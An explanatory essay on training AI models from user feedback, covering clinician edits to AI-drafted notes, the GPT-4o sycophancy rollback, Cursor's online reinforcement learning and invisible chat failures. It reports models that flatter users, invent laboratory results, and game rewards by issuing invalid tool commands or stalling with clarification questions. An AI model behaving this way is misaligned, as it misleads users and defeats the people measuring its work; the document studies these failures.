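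Clinicians create this record by editing the drafts, without filling in a form. They are experts responsible for the final text, and each correction shows exactly which words they rejected. The corrections also cost the vendor nothing extra, unlike the rubrics that physicians write for developers.

### A correction the model could not have made

Suppose a patient with heart failure complains of tiredness, and the AI scribe's draft note ends with "Continue spironolactone." Spironolactone can raise blood potassium. After the visit, the doctor opens that morning's blood test, sees a dangerously high potassium of 6.1, and changes the line to "Potassium 6.1. Stop spironolactone." The correction is right, but the model had only the conversation, in which nobody mentioned the test.

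The simplest way to use the correction is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate the signed note. Training reduces this loss:

loss = −log π(signed note | conversation)

Here π is the probability that the model assigns to the note. The loss is high if the model gave "Potassium 6.1" a low probability, but nothing in the conversation predicts that number. The model can lower its average loss only by writing potassium results about as often as doctors add them, with values from the usual range. The next tired patient's note may then include a realistic potassium result that no laboratory measured.

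The doctor's change is an ungrounded edit, a correction that adds information the model was never given. Jeong and colleagues, most of whom worked or interned at the scribe company Abridge, looked for such edits in the diagnosis and plan part of notes from 30,000 real encounters in more than 50 specialties. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contain at least one.

That figure is less precise than the size of the dataset suggests. A language model flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers checked 20 encounters and confirmed 80% of the flags (0.57 × 0.80 = 45.6%). With only 20 checks, the true share of correct flags could plausibly be between 58% and 92%, which puts the estimate between 33% and 52%. Any ungrounded edits in the unflagged notes would raise it. Even 33% would be a serious problem for a vendor that trained on every signed note.

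The fix is a change to the software, as it is when a kidney result never reaches the model. The vendor could connect the scribe to the laboratory system.

### Why clinicians edit

Some edits have little to do with the model's mistakes. In interviews for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, described correcting transcription errors, statements attributed to the wrong speaker and missing clinical details. They also edited drafts to reduce their legal risk and to meet billing rules.

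The text of an edit often doesn't show why the clinician made it. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 62,811 note sections, looking for words that express doubt. In the passages that clinicians reworded, 4,803 sections gained such words where there had been none, and 3,135 lost them all. The most common swap was from "likely" to "possibly". A doctor who changes "pneumonia" to "likely pneumonia" may be correcting an overconfident model, or may want protection in case the diagnosis is wrong. A model trained on both kinds of edit might express doubt more often without getting any better at placing it where it is needed.

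The shift was small, and about 90% of the sections had no such change in their reworded passages. Some of the changes were probably ordinary rewording, because the list of hedging terms included "or" and "if".

Clinicians added and removed whole sentences much more often than they reworded them. On average they removed 3.4 sentences per section, added 2.6 and reworded 0.8, although a heavily rewritten sentence counted as one removed and one added. The potassium result would be among the additions. But Zhou and colleagues had only the drafts and the final notes, so they couldn't tell whether an added fact had come up in the conversation.

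A few clinicians can also dominate the data. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) classed 84.5% of clinicians as moderate editors and 13.5% as high-intensity editors, who probably restructured whole drafts. Moderate editors removed a net 19 clinical terms on average, and high-intensity editors removed 142. If everyone contributed the same number of notes, the high-intensity editors would account for more than half of the two groups' combined change. A model trained on the pooled edits could learn the editing habits of this small group.

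### Earlier methods trusted every edit

In *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023) trained a small model on real corrections from Abridge's users. They had 215 notes from 10 physicians and used 70 of the notes for training. Their method compares the draft with the edited text word by word. In their example, the draft reads "patient takes one aspirin daily" and the user changes it to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin".

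| Words | What the user did | What training does |
|---|---|---|
| "takes", "one", "daily" | Removed them | Makes them less likely |
| "doesn't want to take" | Added them | Makes them more likely |
| "patient", "aspirin" | Left them unchanged | Makes them more likely |

The loss is −log p for a word the model should write and −log(1 − p) for a word it should avoid, where p is the probability the model gives the word. For a deleted word with p at 0.6, the loss is 0.92, and it falls to 0.11 if training lowers p to 0.1.

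On notes kept out of training, the method scored 62.1 for overlap in medical terms with the edited text, compared with 61.0 for ordinary fine-tuning, but the margins of error overlap. Training on the new notes also lowered the model's score on its original training data from 49.0 to 47.1. Mixing some of that older data back in raised the scores to 63.4 on the new notes and 48.7 on the older data. These results do not show how much the edits improved the model for the physicians, because Yao and colleagues did not score the original model on the edited notes. That comparison would have favoured the original model, because the physicians had edited its drafts.

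They also warned that edits that correct errors need different treatment from edits that reflect personal preferences. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) developed a way to handle preferences without retraining the model. After each edit, a language model writes a short description of the preference that would explain the edit, such as "bullet points, brief". For a new document, the system finds up to five similar past documents, merges their descriptions and adds the result to the prompt.

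Across 200 documents, this reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. GPT-4 simulated the user, so the reduction may differ for real people. Matching to similar documents was essential, because methods that learned a single description for all summaries increased editing by 20% to 35%. A doctor who likes bullet points could get them this way without imposing them on other doctors, and could read the description and correct it. Ungrounded edits would still cause trouble, because the system might record the potassium edit as "prefers recent laboratory results" and then prompt the model for results it doesn't have.

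A vendor that does want to retrain its model must choose how to use the edits. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuning on the edited text with direct preference optimization (DPO), which treats the edited text as better than the draft. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on edits by two kinds of simulated user. Thorough editors fixed everything they disliked, while partial editors fixed only some of it, as a hurried doctor might. The table shows how much editing the trained model's drafts then needed from a thorough editor, relative to the length of the draft, so lower numbers are better.

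| Training method | Summaries, trained on thorough edits | Summaries, trained on partial edits | Emails, trained on thorough edits | Emails, trained on partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning on the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Fine-tuning teaches the model to produce the edited text, so if the user corrected only part of a draft, the model learns to leave the rest uncorrected. It barely helped with summaries when the edits were partial. DPO teaches the model that the edited text is better than the original, without treating it as the goal, and it did better than fine-tuning on both tasks when the edits were partial. But when the edits were thorough, DPO made summaries worse than no training did, and the DPO models tended to repeat themselves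 until they reached the length limit. No method was best in every setting, but Misra and colleagues got the best worst-case results by training several models and choosing which one wrote the next draft based on how much users were editing.

A third option is to use the amount of editing as a penalty in reinforcement learning. The researchers analysed this mathematically but did not test it because it was hard to implement.

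Yao and colleagues and Misra and colleagues both assume that an edit depends only on the draft and the model's input. The potassium edit violates that assumption because it depends on a blood test that only the doctor saw.

### Separating the useful edits

Jeong and colleagues dropped the assumption and sorted edits by three distinctions. They based these on the Abridge data and on earlier studies of clinicians' edits, including Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*

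| Distinction | Example of the first kind | Example of the second kind |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical or non-clinical | Correcting a dose | Turning a paragraph into bullet points |
| Grounded or ungrounded (clinical edits only) | Adding a cough that the patient mentioned | Adding a blood result that the model never saw |
| General or personal | Correcting a wrong diagnosis, as most clinicians would | Writing "y.o." for "year old" |

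Clinical edits include correcting facts, adding omitted information, cutting unnecessary detail, making wording more specific, and changing how certain a statement sounds. An edit that reflects a doctor's personal preference can also be clinical, since doctors differ in how much detail they want about the same problem.

The Abridge notes are private, so the researchers built a public substitute from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records. They selected 5,821 hospital stays, gave three small open models the notes written before discharge, and had them draft the part of the discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay. The models were Google's Gemma 3 (four billion parameters), Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (seven billion) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (eight billion).

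GPT-5.5 then edited the draft in place of a clinician, changing first the medical content and then the style to match the summary that a real clinician had written for that stay. The edits are artificial, but the facts they add come from real clinicians. Many of those facts are missing from the earlier notes, just as the potassium result was missing from the conversation.

A tagger, also built on GPT-5.5, compared each draft with its edited version and divided the changes into separate edits, each made for a single reason. It then labelled every edit using the three distinctions, checking the earlier notes to decide whether a clinical edit was grounded. For Llama's drafts, it found about 25 edits per summary and labelled 28% of them ungrounded. Throwing out every summary with an ungrounded edit would therefore have wasted many good corrections.

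The system reversed only the unwanted edits. It removed added text, put back deleted text and restored the original wording of any replaced text. The researchers made one set of summaries without the ungrounded edits and another without either the ungrounded or the personal edits.

In a case like the potassium edit, reversal would restore "Continue spironolactone" and train the model to imitate a line that the doctor had rejected. Excluding that sentence from the loss would avoid teaching the model either version.

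### What the three models learned

The researchers fine-tuned each model on the unfiltered edits and, separately, on the filtered ones. They compared the new summaries with clinicians' summaries using MEDCON, which scores overlap in medical concepts from 0 to 1. To avoid rewarding lucky guesses, they first removed any facts in the clinicians' summaries that the earlier notes didn't support. They also rated accuracy from 1 to 5 and checked whether the earlier notes supported each statement.

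| Model | Training | Match with clinicians (MEDCON) | Accuracy (1–5) | Supported statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | None | 0.229 | 2.32 | 86% |
| Gemma | All edits | 0.359 | 2.14 | 80% |
| Gemma | Ungrounded edits removed | 0.355 | 3.16 | 88% |
| Qwen | None | 0.253 | 3.39 | 90% |
| Qwen | All edits | 0.380 | 1.94 | 75% |
| Qwen | Ungrounded edits removed | 0.371 | 3.32 | 88% |

Training on all the edits made summaries from Gemma, Qwen and Llama more like clinicians' summaries but less accurate. Llama's match with clinicians' summaries, for example, rose from 0.290 to 0.363, while its accuracy fell from 2.92 to 1.95. A vendor that measured only resemblance would have concluded that all three models had improved. Training Gemma and Qwen without the ungrounded edits kept nearly all of the gain in resemblance, restored most of Qwen's accuracy, and left Gemma more accurate than before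 any training.

The percentages make the filtered Qwen model look slightly safer than it is, because its summaries averaged 220 words and the original model's averaged 109. Assuming one statement per ten words, the original model made about one unsupported statement per summary, the filtered model between two and three, and the model trained on all edits about seven. The filtered model also made about twice as many supported statements as the original. Whether these justify the extra errors depends on how easily a doctor can spot the errors.

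The researchers also trained the three models on summaries that clinicians had written themselves. In all three cases, this again increased the resemblance and reduced the support for the models' statements. So the problem can arise whenever the person who writes the training example knows something that isn't in the model's input, not only when clinicians edit a draft.

Nurse practitioners with hospital experience compared the summaries for 10 hospital stays, and three of them judged each pair. They considered only whether the patient's earlier notes supported the text.

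| Training | Better supported than the original model's summary | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All edits | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Ungrounded edits removed | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Ungrounded and personal edits removed | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The damage from unfiltered edits is clear even in this small sample, and the automatic scores show it too. The sample is too small to rank the two filters. In three of the 30 comparisons, all three nurses gave different answers, and the researchers counted these as ties.

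### How much depends on the tagger

The tagger's judgement of whether an edit was grounded matched the experts' in 75% to 80% of cases, depending on which model had written the draft. To test how missing some ungrounded edits would affect training, Jeong and colleagues retrained Qwen several times, each time removing only some of the edits that the tagger had labelled ungrounded.

| Ungrounded edits removed | Accuracy (1–5) | Match with clinicians (MEDCON) |
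|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.94 | 0.380 |
| 30% | 2.21 | 0.382 |
| 50% | 2.40 | 0.372 |
| 75% | 2.72 | 0.376 |
| 100% | 3.32 | 0.371 |

Filtering helps even if the tagger misses some edits, as the paper concludes, but removing half of the ungrounded edits recovered only a third of the accuracy that removing all of them did. Removing the last quarter accounted for 44% of the recovery, so a vendor with a mediocre tagger would get much less than half the benefit. The ungrounded edits contributed almost nothing to the match with clinicians, so a vendor loses little by removing them aggressively.

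Results were weaker when Claude Opus 4.8, rather than GPT-5.5, did the tagging and reversing. Qwen's accuracy reached 2.85 instead of 3.32, and Gemma's reached 2.68 instead of 3.16. GPT-5.5 had also written the simulated edits, so it may have been unusually good at recognising them. If so, the results with Claude are a better guide to how the method would do on real doctors' edits.

The tagger could barely distinguish general from personal edits. It agreed with experts on 13 of 25 edits (52%). Because it had labelled about half of these edits general and half personal, random labels would have agreed about as often. The experts were unanimous on only 16 of the 25. Removing the edits labelled personal also reduced some of the gains in resemblance to clinicians' summaries, which suggests some of those edits were useful corrections. For now, a vendor would do better to filter out ungrounded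 edits and handle personal preferences through the prompt.

The simulated edits were also much heavier than some real ones. GPT-5.5 nearly tripled the average length of Qwen's drafts, from 107 to 305 words, whereas the Abridge users in 2023 changed only about 6% of the words. Lighter edits would probably have less effect on a model, whether helpful or harmful. The three models were also small and started with low accuracy, so the results might differ for a current frontier model. The experiment gives good evidence that training on unfiltered edits can lead a model to invent facts, but it does not show how large the effect would be in a commercial scribe. No published study appears to compare such a product before and after training on its users' edits.

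### Errors that nobody corrected

Filtering the edits does not remove mistakes that the doctor left in the note. A doctor may leave a sentence unchanged without having checked it, but Yao and colleagues describe unchanged text as "human-verified", and their method makes the model more likely to produce it. Training on the notes from the emergency department trial would discourage wrongly expanded abbreviations in the six cases that doctors corrected, but encourage them in the 16 that doctors missed.

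How much harm an overlooked error does depends on the training method.

| Training method | Potassium result that the doctor added | Wrong abbreviation that the doctor missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the signed note | Teaches the model to write such results | Teaches the model to repeat the error |
| Word-by-word method of Yao and colleagues | Teaches the model to write such results | Teaches the model to repeat the error |
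| DPO | Teaches the model to prefer notes with such results | Has little direct effect |
| Amount of editing as a penalty | Penalises the draft for omitting a fact the model couldn't know | Treats the error as correct, because it needed no editing |

DPO is the exception because its loss depends on the difference between the log probabilities of the draft and the signed note. The log probability of a text is the sum of the log probabilities of its words. Words before the first edit follow the same text in both versions, so their contributions cancel exactly. Identical words after the first edit follow slightly different text, and their contributions mostly cancel. DPO therefore does little to reinforce an error the clinician overlooked, but it doesn't correct the error either.

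Reversing ungrounded edits would not remove these errors, because they were already in the draft. The simulated clinician could also leave some in place, because its instructions allowed it to keep a specific finding that appeared only in the draft, even though a small model might have invented it.

A developer could check the whole signed note, including unedited sentences, against the model's input and exclude unsupported statements from training. This would catch an invented symptom, but it might miss a wrongly expanded "MS" if nothing else in the record showed which disease the patient had. To catch such errors, a second clinician could review a sample of the unedited text. The word-by-word method gives each group of words its own weight in the loss, so a developer could also set the weight for unchanged words to zero and raise it only for passages the second clinician had checked.

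## Ratings and acceptances collected inside products

A signed note shows a vendor every word a clinician changed. The only feedback most AI products record is a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, or whether the user accepted a suggestion. A click doesn't show what was wrong with an answer, but it takes a second, and a company can collect clicks from millions of people. The company also knows how many answers it showed, so it can calculate how often users rate them badly. Drug and device regulators lack the denominator to calculate such rates from the reports they receive.

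OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a code editor, have both described how they used such clicks to train models. OpenAI withdrew its model within days, and Cursor made its model the default.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

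In post-training, OpenAI uses several reward signals to score the model's answers, including whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI had a good reason to add it, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

But the signals compete, and their relative weights determine what the model learns. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so their ratings probably made the model more sycophantic still.

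Suppose a pharmacist asks ChatGPT to confirm the standard dose for a patient with failing kidneys. Of two possible answers, one corrects the pharmacist and the other agrees. The scores and weights in this example are invented, because OpenAI has not published its own.

| Answer | Primary signal | User ratings | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
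| "No, reduce the dose" | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| "Yes, that dose is fine" | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Training favours the wrong answer once ratings make up more than 43% of the total. This can happen even if everyone rates honestly, because most people who are told they were right leave satisfied.

It is less certain how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy in combination with the others. OpenAI has not published a comparison of the update with and without the ratings.

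### Why the testers lost the argument

OpenAI had checked the update in three main ways before release. It ran automated tests, and the results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. It asked internal experts to talk to the model. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's.

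Some of the expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Others were more concerned about a change in tone and style. None named sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk for a while. The users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few testers' impressions. It released the update because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

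The A/B test was a poor check on this update. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of clicks. A model trained to earn approval should get more of it, whether its answers are better or just more flattering. A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more certain that people liked the model. The testers applied a different standard, so their doubts, though vague, gave OpenAI information that more clicks could not have provided.

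OpenAI promised several changes to its release process:

- It would treat problems of behaviour, such as hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release.
- It would announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

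In its first statement, OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it collects and uses feedback. This is the most direct remedy for the problem in the pharmacist example, but it is hard to do because someone must check later whether the pharmacist was still satisfied.

The new rules leave room for judgment. Six months later OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant even though it scored slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance. The expert testers specialise in model behaviour and are not practising pharmacists or lawyers, so they may be no more likely than other users to notice a wrong dose.

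### Training on the Tab key

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it in the editor. The programmer presses Tab to accept the suggestion or keeps typing to ignore it. The model runs every time somebody types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day.

In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explained in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains the model on these reactions. They wanted to reduce unwanted suggestions, which distract programmers. When nobody could predict the next edit, the model should show nothing.

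An older solution is to filter the suggestions. In 2022 the programmer Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a small separate model with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself to hold back, using three rewards:

| What happens | Reward |
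|---|---|
| The programmer accepts the suggestion | 0.75 |
| The programmer rejects it | −0.25 |
| The model shows nothing | 0 |

If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15. Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. A company can set any threshold t by rewarding acceptance with 1 − t and rejection with −t. For a threshold of 90%, the rewards would be 0.1 and −0.9. Cursor's actual formula is more complicated and also accounts for the suggestion's length.

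The training method, called policy gradient, changes the parameters in this direction:

average of [reward × gradient of log π(suggestion | code)]

Here π is the probability that the model gives to a suggestion, and the gradient is the change in parameters that would raise the logarithm of that probability fastest. Accepted suggestions have a positive reward, so they become more likely, and rejected ones become less likely. The average is correct only for suggestions that the current model made. After each update, the existing clicks are responses to the previous model's suggestions, so Cursor has to release the new version and collect new ones. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

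The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). For example, if the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and they would accept 303. Rejections would fall from 700 to 487, so the main benefit would be about 30% fewer unwanted suggestions.

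This is good evidence that training on clicks quickly changed the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the code got better, since a programmer may accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later.

### Shortcuts to a higher score

GitHub originally tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but the company's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Suppose programmers accept 60% of suggested closing brackets and 30% of suggested 200-character functions. The brackets have twice the acceptance rate, but each suggested bracket saves an average of 0.6 characters of typing, compared with 60 for each suggested function.

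GitHub therefore began to count the characters that programmers accept and then keep. Its new model raised this figure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. But an early version of its reinforcement learning favoured longer completions too strongly, and the model padded its code with comments, which are notes for human readers that don't affect how a program runs. GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments. It also checks whether projects still build and pass their tests with the model's code, a check that programmers' reactions can't influence.

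Cursor then extended its method from single suggestions to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code to complete a whole task. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. In each round, Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of words) from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards and updates the model. Cursor releases the new version if it passes regression tests. A round takes about five hours.

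In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The model also responded 10.3% faster. These gains are modest. Code that a programmer keeps is better evidence of quality than a thumbs-up, because keeping bad code causes the programmer trouble.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding any training example in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. If a task has an 80% chance of failure, with a reward of −1, and a 20% chance of success, with a reward of 1, attempting it earns −0.6 on average. An invalid command avoided that expected penalty because the example was dropped from training. Training therefore encouraged invalid commands on tasks that the model was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting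 invalid commands as failures.

The other shortcut was harder to recognise because it resembled something Cursor wants the model to do, which is to ask the user to clarify an ambiguous request. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, and code it didn't write could not lower its reward. The model learned to put off risky edits by asking for clarification, and the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

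Both shortcuts let the model do nothing for a reward of zero, an option Cursor had deliberately given Tab. That option works for unrequested suggestions but not for assigned tasks. Similarly, if a medical chatbot's developer penalised wrong doses but never penalised "ask your doctor", training would push the chatbot towards giving that answer to everyone, including doctors.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes gaming more likely but also easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users who are trying to finish their work object. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a model that earns more of it must be better. The GPT-4o update shows why that condition matters. Real users seemed to like the updated model in the A/B test, but OpenAI withdrew it within days.

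### Why acceptance means more in code

Flattery can't make bad code run, so a programmer who accepts a bad suggestion may see an error message within seconds, or a failed test within minutes, and can easily undo the change. The same programmer usually discovers the mistake, in the same software that recorded the acceptance. Composer typically gets users' reactions within an hour of suggesting an edit.

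A lawyer who accepts a badly drafted clause may not discover the problem until the parties dispute it years later, by which time the developer will have replaced the model many times. A doctor who accepts a wrong dose may never see the patient again, and if another hospital treats the resulting complication, no record links it to the doctor's acceptance of the dose. Such mistakes are also expensive to undo, and sometimes can't be undone.

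The harm from a wrong acceptance matters because Cursor's illustrative reward is 0.75 for every accepted suggestion, right or wrong. Suppose users accept 90% of a model's suggestions, and 2% of those they accept contain an error they miss. With a reward of −0.25 for each rejection, the average reward is 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.65. Suppose also that each missed error has a true value of −1 in code, where it wastes a few minutes, and −100 in medicine.

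| | Reward that training sees | True average value |
|---|---|---|
| Code (a missed error is worth −1) | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Medicine (a missed error is worth −100) | 0.65 | −1.16 |

Users behave identically in both cases, but the reward is nearly right for code and has the wrong sign for medicine. The 2% figure may be optimistic, because the doctors in the emergency department trial missed most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations.

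Some programming errors are also damaging and slow to surface. A security flaw can pass every test and remain in a program for years, and a model trained on acceptances isn't penalized for it. Feedback may also slow down as agents take on longer jobs and return to the user only every few hours. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on such work to be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

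### Conversations that end without a complaint

Many users give no reaction, which a developer might mistake for success. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, estimated how misleading that would be. They had Claude Opus 4.6 look for failures in 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, which users had agreed to make public in exchange for free access. They counted a failure as visible if the user reacted to it, for example by correcting the model, complaining or repeating the request, and as invisible otherwise.

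| Outcome | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 37,443 | |
| Invisible failure | 49,368 | 79% |
| Visible failure | 7,632 | 12% |
| Some failures visible, others not | 5,557 | 9% |

If a developer had labelled every conversation without a visible failure as a success, 57% of those labels would have been wrong (49,368 of 86,811).

The most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the user leaves without getting what they needed and without saying so. In the "silent mismatch", the model competently answers a slightly different question from the one the user meant to ask. In the "confidence trap", the most worrying pattern for professional work, the model states something false with complete certainty, and the user accepts it and might even give it a thumbs-up.

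The 79% figure should be treated with some caution, partly because users sent only one message in 63% of the conversations and so could not complain in a later one. Among longer conversations, invisible failures made up 50% of the total. The verdicts also came from an AI model. It agreed with a second model, GPT-5.4, on 94% of them (a kappa of 0.84), but both worked from the same summary of warning signs, which they and a third model had prepared. When the two models judged the conversations directly, agreement fell to 86% and kappa to 0.62, and neither level of agreement establishes how often the models were right.

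Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single-message prompts to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but the method made this almost inevitable because no user saw the new answers and could object to them. The lower failure rate is the more useful finding, because it means that silence from today's users is much more likely to indicate success than it was in 2023.

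Among the ten most common subjects, software development had the strongest association with visible failures. The researchers suggest that programmers can easily check the answers and tend to object when the model gets something wrong. This supports training on programmers' reactions. But programmers' quickness to notice errors could also lead an AI developer who compares complaint rates across professions to conclude wrongly that its model is worst at programming.

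### Whose use can train a model

The company first needs permission to train on the conversation. Whether it has permission depends mostly on the type of account, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. OpenAI may train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out. If a user who has opted out then clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation.

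The default is reversed for business customers. OpenAI doesn't train on their data unless the organisation opts in, and in January 2026 it listed ChatGPT for Healthcare, its product for hospitals, among the services this covers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* sets a stricter policy, stating without exceptions that the company does not use content from the product of that name to train its models. The product is free to verified American doctors, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists, so the policy excludes the corrections that would be most valuable for training.

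| Account | Can ordinary conversations train the model? | What if the user rates an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal ChatGPT | Yes, unless the user opts out | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | No | OpenAI lists no exception for ratings |
| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Healthcare | No, unless the organisation opts in | OpenAI does not appear to have published a specific rule |
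| OpenAI's API, through which programmers build products | No, unless the organisation opts in | The user can share the conversation only if the organisation's owner has allowed it |
| Anthropic's commercial products | No, unless the customer joins a partner programme | Anthropic may train on the whole conversation |

The two companies differ on who can consent. For its API, OpenAI leaves the decision to the customer's management. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* explains that the feedback button in the Playground, a web page for trying out models, stays hidden until an account owner enables it. A user who then clicks thumbs-down can choose to send OpenAI the conversation up to that point, including any uploaded files. OpenAI asks customers not to share sensitive or confidential data this way, which rules out most real patient cases.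 It also offers some customers free use of its models if they share their traffic.

Anthropic may train on material that users of its commercial products, such as Claude for Work, report with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but it doesn't otherwise train on chats from those products. A nurse who clicks thumbs-down on a bad summary could therefore release a conversation that the hospital's contract would normally keep out of training, perhaps without realising it. The button makes reporting very easy, but a cautious hospital may tell staff never to use it.

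Anthropic stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's and customer's identities before using it. This protects the nurse, but it also means nobody can ask the nurse what was wrong with the summary. The stored record also leaves out the raw content of connected sources, such as files in Google Drive, unless somebody copied it into the conversation. If the model gave a wrong dose because it read an old dosing table in the hospital's shared files, the record may lack the document that would explain the error.

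Under these rules, a doctor who uses a personal ChatGPT account, perhaps against the hospital's policy, supplies training data by default, while one who uses the version made for clinicians supplies none. A model can therefore get more of its medical feedback from unofficial use and from patients than from doctors using approved tools.

### Chats that draw on health records

OpenAI recently widened this gap. It lets American users connect their medical records to ChatGPT, and when it introduced an early version of this feature in January 2026, it promised not to train its foundation models on conversations there. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) repeated the promise in July and said it applied whatever training setting the user had chosen. OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* still included the promise in early November.

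OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice*, updated on 19 November 2026, reversed it. OpenAI may now use conversations that refer to connected records, and content derived from them, to improve its models, unless the user has turned training off. It still doesn't train on the synced records themselves, but a potassium result quoted in an answer counts as part of the conversation.

As a result, a patient's chat about a high potassium result may train the model, but a doctor's chat about the same result in ChatGPT for Clinicians will not. If ChatGPT wrongly tells the patient not to worry, the patient has good reason to click thumbs-up.

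## Bug bounties and structured flaw reports for model behaviour

In a bug bounty, a company pays reporters who prove a fault, which takes more work than clicking a rating button. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run bounties, but they pay mostly for faults in the software around their models, so a pharmacist who proves that a model gives wrong doses will usually earn nothing.

### How a software bounty works

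Suppose a programmer finds that a chatbot's website lets one customer open another customer's files. The programmer first checks that the fault is in scope, meaning that the company accepts reports about that product and type of fault, and then sends the steps to reproduce it. Under its May 2026 policy, Anthropic pays nothing if its staff can't reproduce the fault, and rewards only the first person to report it. It promises to acknowledge each report within three business days.

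Staff then rate the fault's severity, which determines the payment. In 2024 OpenAI started from a standard scale published by Bugcrowd, a company that manages bounties, and adjusted the rating for likelihood and impact. It offered $200 to $6,500 per vulnerability, with a maximum of $20,000. By November 2026 the maximum was $172,000, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026).

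Probing someone else's computer system can be illegal even if the aim is to help. Companies therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow rules such as looking at no more data than they need. Anthropic reserves the right to decide who has acted in good faith.

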